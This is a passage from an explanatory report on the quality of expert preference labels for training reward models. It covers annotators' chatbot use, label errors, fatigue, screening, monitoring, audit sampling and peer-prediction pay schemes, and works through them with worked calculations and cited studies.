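both wrong = 0.64 × 0.0376 + 0.32 × 0.0485 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.0496

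The raters therefore agree on 68.9% of questions, and 92.8% of the agreed labels are correct (0.6392 / 0.6888). The same calculation for other shares gives:

| LLM-written labels | Agreement | Accuracy of agreed labels | Wrong but agreed, per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7% | 94.5% | 376 |
| 20% | 68.9% | 92.8% | 496 |
| 60% | 78.3% | 84.8% | 1,193 |

At 20% chatbot use, agreement hardly changes, so the supplier notices nothing. At 60%, agreement is almost ten points higher, which looks like an improvement, but the number of wrong labels that both raters give more than triples, to 1,193. In 900 of those cases, both raters submitted the same chatbot answer. In another 233, one rater used the chatbot and the other made the same mistake by chance. Keeping only agreed labels removes most of the mistakes that people make independently, but it keeps every mistake that both raters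 copy from the chatbot.

Agreement still goes up and accuracy still goes down, though by less, if raters use different chatbots. Suppose each rater who uses an LLM picks a different one, and the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues measured for three recent models. At 60%, agreement is 72.4% and the accuracy of agreed labels is 87.6%.

### How accurate the chatbot would have to be

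An accuracy of 75% is low for a current chatbot on ordinary questions. It is more realistic for the questions developers pay experts to answer, because developers often choose questions their models get wrong. The next table varies the chatbot's accuracy and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Average label, 60% LLM-written | Agreed labels, 20% LLM-written | Agreed labels, 60% LLM-written |
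|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.2% | 92.8% | 84.8% |
| 85% | 83.2% | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 86.2% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 89.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The conclusion reverses when the chatbot's accuracy is above about 93.5%. Raising the LLM-written share from 20% to 60% then makes the agreed labels more accurate. The average label improves once the chatbot is more accurate than people working without it, who reach 80.6%. Between 80.6% and 93.5%, more LLM use therefore improves the average label but makes the agreed labels, which the supplier trusts most, less accurate.

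A little LLM use is easier to justify than a lot. If a chatbot writes 20% of the labels and is right more than 85.5% of the time, the labels that raters agree on are more accurate than with no LLM use, because most pairs still include at least one independent judgment. LLM use also gives the supplier more agreed labels to sell. When a 90% accurate chatbot writes 60% of the labels, raters agree on 82.7% of questions, compared with 68.7% when they don't use one.

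The three models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, just below the point of reversal. That point would fall if the human annotators were less accurate. If annotators answer the easy questions themselves and give the chatbot the hard ones, its labels will be less accurate than its overall score suggests.

### Why more data cures only some errors

A reward model's training data rarely contains the same pair of answers many times, but the same features recur often, such as a warning about bleeding or a friendly tone. Each label raises or lowers the score the model gives a feature. If the mistakes are random, some raise the score and others lower it, so with enough data they largely cancel.

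In the earlier example, 90% of competent physicians preferred Answer A, and randomly flipping a fifth of the labels reduced A's recorded share to 74%. A single label then has a 26% chance of favoring B, but a majority of 25 such labels has only a 0.5% chance. The flips still shrink the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers from 2.2 to about 1.0, so the model ranks A first with less confidence.

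Now suppose a shared belief about spacing doses leads annotators to choose B 60% of the time. The majority of 25 labels then has an 85% chance of favoring B, and adding more labels only moves that chance closer to 100%.

Averaging also needs more labels than narrow fields may have. If a rare drug interaction appears in only three labels, and errors flip labels at random, the majority label is wrong 17% of the time. Random errors are therefore more harmful in expert data than people usually assume, because the subjects with the fewest specialists probably also have the fewest labels.

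Tired annotators lean toward reassuring answers, and averaging their labels doesn't remove this bias, even if each of them judges independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that correlation between annotators makes the average less precise, so the size of the bias is harder to estimate.

Even a small lean can grow when the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores. The training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting behavior. Under ideal optimization, the effect of the lean is:

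factor by which the odds change = e^(change in score difference / strength of the penalty)

In the earlier case, tired annotators raise the rate at which reassuring answers are chosen from 50% to 53%, which changes the score difference by 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the reassuring answer rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. A chatbot that would have given each of two answers half the time now gives the reassuring one 77% of the time. The 77% figure is only illustrative, because a stronger penalty would limit the change and real training does not reach the ideal optimum.

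### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can test this by spoiling some labels on purpose. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia, a small open model, on preference labels that Anthropic had published. They flipped labels either at random or by length, so that the labels favored shorter answers. The table gives their results for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. It shows how often the trained model preferred the same answer as people did in test data. Guessing would score 50%.

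| Flip rate | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Random label flips at a rate of 10% lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Length-dependent flips at the same nominal rate lowered it by almost twelve, leaving the model barely better than chance. That drop is surprisingly large if 90% of the labels were still correct, and raising the rate to 40% did not lower accuracy further. The nominal rate may therefore not be the share of all labels that changed, so the comparison is stronger evidence that length-dependent flips do more harm than of how much more they do.

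Methods built to tolerate wrong labels did not necessarily help. At length-dependent error rates of 20% and above, one of them, Dr. DPO, did worse than ordinary DPO. The method Cho and colleagues propose held up better, although they had an interest in showing that.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models tolerate a lot of randomness in their training labels. The researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

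| Arbitrary labels | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

An arbitrary choice between two answers is right half the time, so when 50% of labels are arbitrary, only about a quarter are wrong. Half the labels still carry no information, yet a model trained on such a set scored less than five points below one trained with 25% arbitrary labels. The losses were larger for reasoning and difficult chat questions, which are closer to expert work.

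The same experiment also shows that systematic errors aren't always worse. The labels recorded how strongly a rater preferred an answer, and the researchers shifted these ratings systematically along the scale. Performance stayed almost the same, probably because the shift wasn't tied to anything in the answers, so the reward model had no false rule to learn. A physician who calls every preference "strong" does little harm compared with one who always prefers the longer answer and so teaches the model to write at length.

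Even the labels treated as clean in such experiments contain errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in Anthropic's published data are noisy. If all of those preferences were wrong, a perfect model would match only about 61% of the test labels. The small model that Cho and colleagues trained matched 63.3%, so either it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes or many of the noisy labels are not mistakes.

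The second explanation is probably part of the answer. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people mostly agree when one answer ignores an explicit instruction, but disagree more when one answer is practical and the other is sympathetic. A rested specialist could therefore choose carefully between two correct replies about warfarin, one brisk and one kind, and still produce a label that counts as noisy.

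## What reduces each failure, and at what cost

More data cannot correct a mistake that annotators share, so a supplier has to prevent such mistakes or pay someone to find them. Both cost money and take up experts' time, and fixing one failure can make another worse.

### License checks and trial tasks

A supplier checks an applicant's identity by comparing their photo identification with a live image, and checks their license by looking up their name in the official register. This takes minutes, but it does not test how well the applicant labels.

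A paid trial task tests that directly. The applicant does a few real tasks on a video call while an expert watches and asks about their choices. The supplier pays both the applicant and the expert, so the trial costs far more.

The order of the checks matters, as an invented example shows. Of the 397 people in the earlier example who claimed expertise in drug interactions, 100 were experts. Suppose a license check costs $20 and passes 95% of experts and 5% of impostors. Suppose also that a two-hour trial costs $600, at $150 an hour for each of the two people involved, and passes 90% of experts and 10% of impostors.

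| Screening | Total cost | Experts left | Impostors left | Share who are experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License check only | $7,900 | 95 | 15 | 86% |
| Observed trial only | $238,000 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| License check, then trial | $74,000 | 86 | 1 | 98% |

Using both checks costs about $860 per expert hired. The calculation assumes that they fail independently, which is optimistic if the impostors with the best documents are also the best prepared. It also leaves out a benefit of the trial, which can reject real physicians who rate answers badly. In fields without a license register, such as physics, screening has to rely mostly on the trial.

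The main objection to a trial is that people may work differently when someone is watching. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence of a "laboratory effect" in medical imaging, where performance in experiments differs from performance in the clinic. A short trial is also imprecise, as Palermo's ten-answer qualification test showed. In addition, the observer has to come from the same small pool of experts.

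### Fixed limits or self-chosen sessions

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* found that raters of spoken English did best with three two-hour sessions a day. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give nearly opposite advice for breast screening. They recommend letting specialists read up to 200 women's mammograms in one session, choose their own breaks and work without interruptions. False alarms fell as sessions went on and rose again after breaks, so compulsory breaks could increase the number of healthy women sent for tests.

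The advice differs partly because the tasks differ. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their results to apply best to radiology and pathology work that specialists do at their own pace. They cite rules that require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. In one airport study, a decline appeared mainly when the images came quickly.

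Self-chosen sessions therefore probably suit reviewers who search finished labels for an occasional serious mistake without a deadline. Fixed limits seem safer for people who apply a rubric to one answer after another or who have a target time for comparing long answers, because that work is closer to scoring speech.

Free choice also requires that annotators can stop without penalty, and many can't count on that. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Katya's story, reports that after Mercor canceled her first project within days, she received a new offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Nobody set the length of that session, but fear of losing the work strongly influenced it.

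*BanglaMemeX* (2026), a project that labeled 3,000 Bangla memes, required annotators to take a break of 10 to 15 minutes away from the screen after every 45 to 50 minutes of work. If a supplier pays for these breaks, each hour of labeling costs 20% to 33% more. The project also set a soft cap of 40 to 50 memes a day, over sessions of six to seven hours. The cap was based on annotators' reports that they became less attentive beyond it, not on a measured fall in accuracy.

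Abdulmumin and colleagues propose two measures that need no extra budget, but they tested neither. One is a fixed period in which everyone must finish a batch, and the other is an alert when an annotator gives the same label many times in a row. In their last batch, the first and last labels on a tweet were more than 20 days apart on average, so a fixed period would probably raise agreement. But agreement would also rise if annotators working at the same time conferred, and a deadline might lead some of them to use a chatbot.

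A supplier could also assign work according to how tired annotators are. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* reports a simulation in which assigning work by past accuracy, mood and fatigue reduced errors. In practice, experts would have to let the supplier track their moods.

### Asking people not to use chatbots

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether requests and obstacles to copying discourage LLM use. In July 2023, the researchers asked 720 Prolific workers to summarize medical abstracts and randomly split them into nine groups. They asked some groups to summarize "in your own words" and others directly not to use LLMs. For some workers, they also showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. They then used a text classifier to estimate how many summaries came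 from an LLM.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated LLM use by more than 40%. Each group had about 80 people, so the estimate for any one group is uncertain. The 27.6% could be from 21% to 35%, and the 15.8% from 12% to 20%. Across all the groups, the indirect request lowered use by about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. A supplier that wants a ban should therefore state it directly.

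Both measures are cheap, but the direct request may have lowered quality. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those from workers who got the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential terms. Misclassification could explain part of this apparent loss, if a chatbot wrote some of the good "human" summaries in the other groups. Summaries that the classifier attributed to LLMs kept 40.1% of the essential terms, compared with 31.2% for those it judged human. Banning LLMs may therefore still lower quality for a buyer who wants the best summary, but it is less of a risk for one who wants a physician's independent choice between two answers.

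The rates are out of date, and the workers were not specialists. In Xu and Malkin's more recent test, disabling copy and paste reduced LLM use without improving the data.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about their own studies. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen responses that they believed came from an LLM. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies. These figures don't show what share of answers came from LLMs, and researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond to the survey.

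Of the 44 researchers who had seen LLM use, 41 had expected it, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Of these 31, 21 had warned workers, 19 had included attention checks and 10 had disabled copying and pasting. The survey can't show whether these precautions work, because only researchers who had already seen LLM use were asked about them. This excluded anyone whose precautions had succeeded completely. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning might give some workers the idea of using an LLM.

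### Monitoring software and false accusations

Monitoring software records annotators' actions, such as typing, copying and switching windows, and can provide evidence even when the label is a single letter. Before their main experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues gave 168 workers the same task without any instructions about LLMs. The classifier classified 55% of the summaries as LLM-written when the worker had copied text, compared with 9% of the other summaries.

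Copying is therefore a useful sign of language model use but a poor basis for punishment. About 53% of the workers copied something. A supplier that dismissed all of them would have lost about 89 people, including about 40 whose summaries the classifier labeled as human-written. The classifier makes mistakes, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Monitoring also causes problems when nobody is cheating. The platform that rewarded mouse movement discouraged Salomons from tasks that involved reading. Recording a physician's screen may capture private messages or patients' details. Specialists with other sources of income can also refuse to install the software.

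Researchers often punish workers on weaker evidence. Of the 44 surveyed researchers who said they had seen LLM use, 28 cited an AI-like writing style as a sign and 28 cited unusual speed. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Some of these decisions were surely right, but the survey has no independent record of who used an LLM.

A falsely accused annotator loses income and reputation, and in a small field the remaining annotators' work also becomes harder to check. If a supplier has three toxicologists and wrongly dismisses one, it has no third expert to settle disagreements between the other two, and it can no longer estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree.

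A developer can discard a label on weaker evidence than it would need to dismiss an annotator, because losing a label does much less harm. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing a study's results with and without the suspect answers. A developer could do the same by training one reward model on all the data and another on the data without the suspect labels.

Before dismissing an annotator, the supplier could ask them to explain several labels on a call. Fifteen minutes of a specialist's time costs $50 at $200 an hour. Cox reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects are not allowed to tell contractors what made them suspicious. A conversation about the medical reasoning would follow that rule and still give an honest physician a chance to respond. The call could wrongly count against people who judge well but explain themselves badly, especially in a second language.

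### Banning LLMs or allowing disclosed use

Supporters of a ban argue that a buyer who would accept a chatbot's answer has no reason to pay a person. In the survey, 14 of the 120 researchers who gave a view on acceptable use said workers should never use LLMs. A ban is also simple to explain, whereas a worker who may use a chatbot for grammar but not for judgment has to decide where one ends and the other begins.

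Supporters of disclosure reply that a total ban forbids harmless help. The rules on OpenAI projects prohibit the writing assistant Grammarly as well as ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). A physician who judges well but writes English slowly may need such a tool. Of the 120 researchers, 61 accepted some limited use; 22 of them mentioned polishing text and 10 mentioned having people check an LLM's draft. Another 40 accepted unrestricted use in some settings, mainly in studies of how people work with LLMs.

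Disclosure works only if people admit what they did. In the prevention experiment, strict checks caught 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted text from ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted using an LLM. Annotators have even more reason to stay silent if they expect to earn less for a disclosed label or lose the contract. Bans also depend on honesty. ICML's hidden instructions showed that some reviewers broke a rule they had accepted.

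The better rule on chatbot use probably depends on the type of label. For a choice or a score, banning annotators from having a chatbot decide protects the expert judgment the buyer is paying for. For a written explanation, the supplier could allow polishing with a chatbot if annotators submit their choice first and record which tool they used and for what. An ideal answer that will be used to train a model needs a stricter rule, because even polishing can pass on the chatbot's style.

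If the supplier allows chatbot drafts, it should pay for the time needed to check them. Otherwise annotators have a reason to approve every draft.

### Where to spend scarce second opinions

Suppose a specialist has time to recheck only some of a batch. With a random sample, the chance of catching at least one fault is:

chance = 1 − (1 − fault rate × share of faults the checker recognizes)^(number of labels checked)

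If 10% of the labels are faulty and the checker recognizes every fault, checking 29 labels gives a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty label. A checker who misses some faults has to check more labels to have the same chance.

| Faults the checker recognizes | Chance of catching at least one in 29 labels | Labels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 29 |
| 85% | 92% | 34 |
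| 70% | 88% | 42 |
| 50% | 77% | 59 |
| 25% | 52% | 119 |

The formula assumes the checker is equally likely to recognize every fault. If half the faults come from the belief about spacing doses and the checker shares that belief, the checker will miss those faults no matter how many labels they read.

Checkers also reject some sound labels by mistake. A checker who wrongly rejects 5% of sound labels has a 77% chance of rejecting at least one in a batch of 29 sound labels. A single rejection is therefore a reason to consult another expert, not to reject the batch.

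Even a perfect checker who finds no faults in 29 labels has shown only that a fault rate above about 10% is unlikely. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, the checker would have to read 299 labels and find no faults.

Random checks can estimate a batch's fault rate but find few of its faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are faulty, and 60 of those are among 200 labels flagged as suspicious by a warning sign. A perfect checker who reads 100 labels at random will find about 10 faults. If the checker instead reads 30 at random and 70 from the flagged group, they will find about 24.

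One such warning sign is disagreement with the developer's own model. It identifies annotators who misread the question, but it is unlikely to flag the labels of someone who copies a similar chatbot, because those labels agree with the model. The random checks are therefore still needed. They also give the only unbiased estimate of the fault rate, since the flagged labels were selected for being more likely to be faulty.

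The supplier should also reserve some of the extra judgments for disputes. Two physicians who are each right 85% of the time disagree on about 26% of labels, so 100 extra judgments cover only about 80 labels if a third physician settles every dispute. The second physician should judge before seeing the first label, which takes longer than approving it but keeps the judgment independent. The supplier should check rubrics first, because a mistake in one can affect thousands of scores.

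### Paying raters according to one another's answers

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so the buyer doesn't need an answer key. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) traces the idea to work by Miller and others in 2005.

Paying annotators simply for agreeing can reward them for choosing answers they know are wrong. Suppose two physicians each earn $1 whenever they match. One sees that Answer A is right but thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will choose Answer B, which has a warmer tone. That physician can expect to earn an average of 30 cents by choosing A and 70 cents by choosing B.

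Better versions subtract how often the raters' answers to different pairs match. In the opening example of kappa, the two physicians agreed on 85% of pairs and would match by chance on 50%, so they would score 35 percentage points. A physician who always chose B would score zero.

This version also fails when raters use the same LLM. If two raters copy a chatbot that chooses A half the time, their labels match 100% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on different pairs. Their score is the 50-point difference, so they earn more than the physicians. Other versions base pay on mutual information, which measures how much one rater's labels reveal about another's. They have the same weakness because each copier's labels reveal the other's completely.

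Zhang and colleagues' method for LLM use corrects this by comparing only questions on which the buyer's own LLM gave the same answer. They tested it on 10,461 comparisons of model answers, each rated by two ordinary labelers and two experts. They then replaced some of the labelers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label.

The new method scored a randomly chosen real labeler above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of trials, this rate was 77% or lower for the new method and 45% or lower for the alternatives, so the alternatives ranked cheats above real labelers more often than not.

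An 85% success rate is still too low for automatic dismissals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators cheat, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flags 5% of the honest annotators would flag about 43 cheats and 45 honest annotators.

The method is fairly cheap because the buyer only needs an LLM to answer some of the questions. Half of them was usually enough to beat the version that ignores the LLM. Older methods can work as well when there are few cheats or each uses a different model, since their answers then stand out from those of the other annotators.

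*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings. Raters rank several answers and earn money for each pair that another rater puts in the same order. Four answers make six pairs, so two rankings that differ by one swap of adjacent answers match on five. Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking is the best strategy when raters form their impressions independently, each rater is more likely to order a pair correctly than wrongly, and no answer looks like the favorite in advance.

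Those conditions can fail in expert annotation. Raters who consult the same chatbot do not form independent impressions, and raters who know that their colleagues like long answers can guess which answer will be the favorite. Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings and people's sushi preferences, not on expert labels.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) proposes methods that keep honesty the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. Under most earlier methods, honesty earns the highest average score, which is enough only if a rater values every extra point equally. An annotator who loses the job below a certain score might prefer a safe score to a higher average.

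*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to written answers. A model tries to predict one participant's answer using another's, and the score depends on how much the second answer improves the prediction. The participants were language models, but a supplier could try the same approach on annotators' explanations.

All these methods need several people to judge the same items. In a pool of two toxicologists, each one's pay would depend entirely on the other, so a careful one would lose money whenever the other was careless. Audits by an outside specialist suit such a pool better, though they cost more per label.

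### Pay, time and notice

Better working conditions could reduce several failures at once. Annotators who know they will have work tomorrow can stop when tired, and those with enough time have less need for a chatbot. The evidence is mostly indirect. Many respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues recommended short, meaningful tasks, but only two mentioned incentives such as fair pay and realistic deadlines as a way to reduce LLM use. These were opinions rather than measured effects. In Penn Medicine's experiment, higher payments did not make people more honest about whether they qualified.

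If a worker has 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours a week, as in the earlier example, paying for waiting time would raise the supplier's wage bill by 28%. The same budget would then buy 22% fewer labels. If errors are random, accuracy would have to rise from 80% to roughly 82% for a majority vote with fewer labels to stay about as reliable. That is a modest improvement, but paying for waiting time might not produce it.

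Longer time limits are expensive too. The retail specialist's target for one task fell from eight hours to three and a half, which at an assumed $50 an hour cuts the price from $400 to $175. That saving is lost if the annotator meets the shorter target by submitting a chatbot's work.
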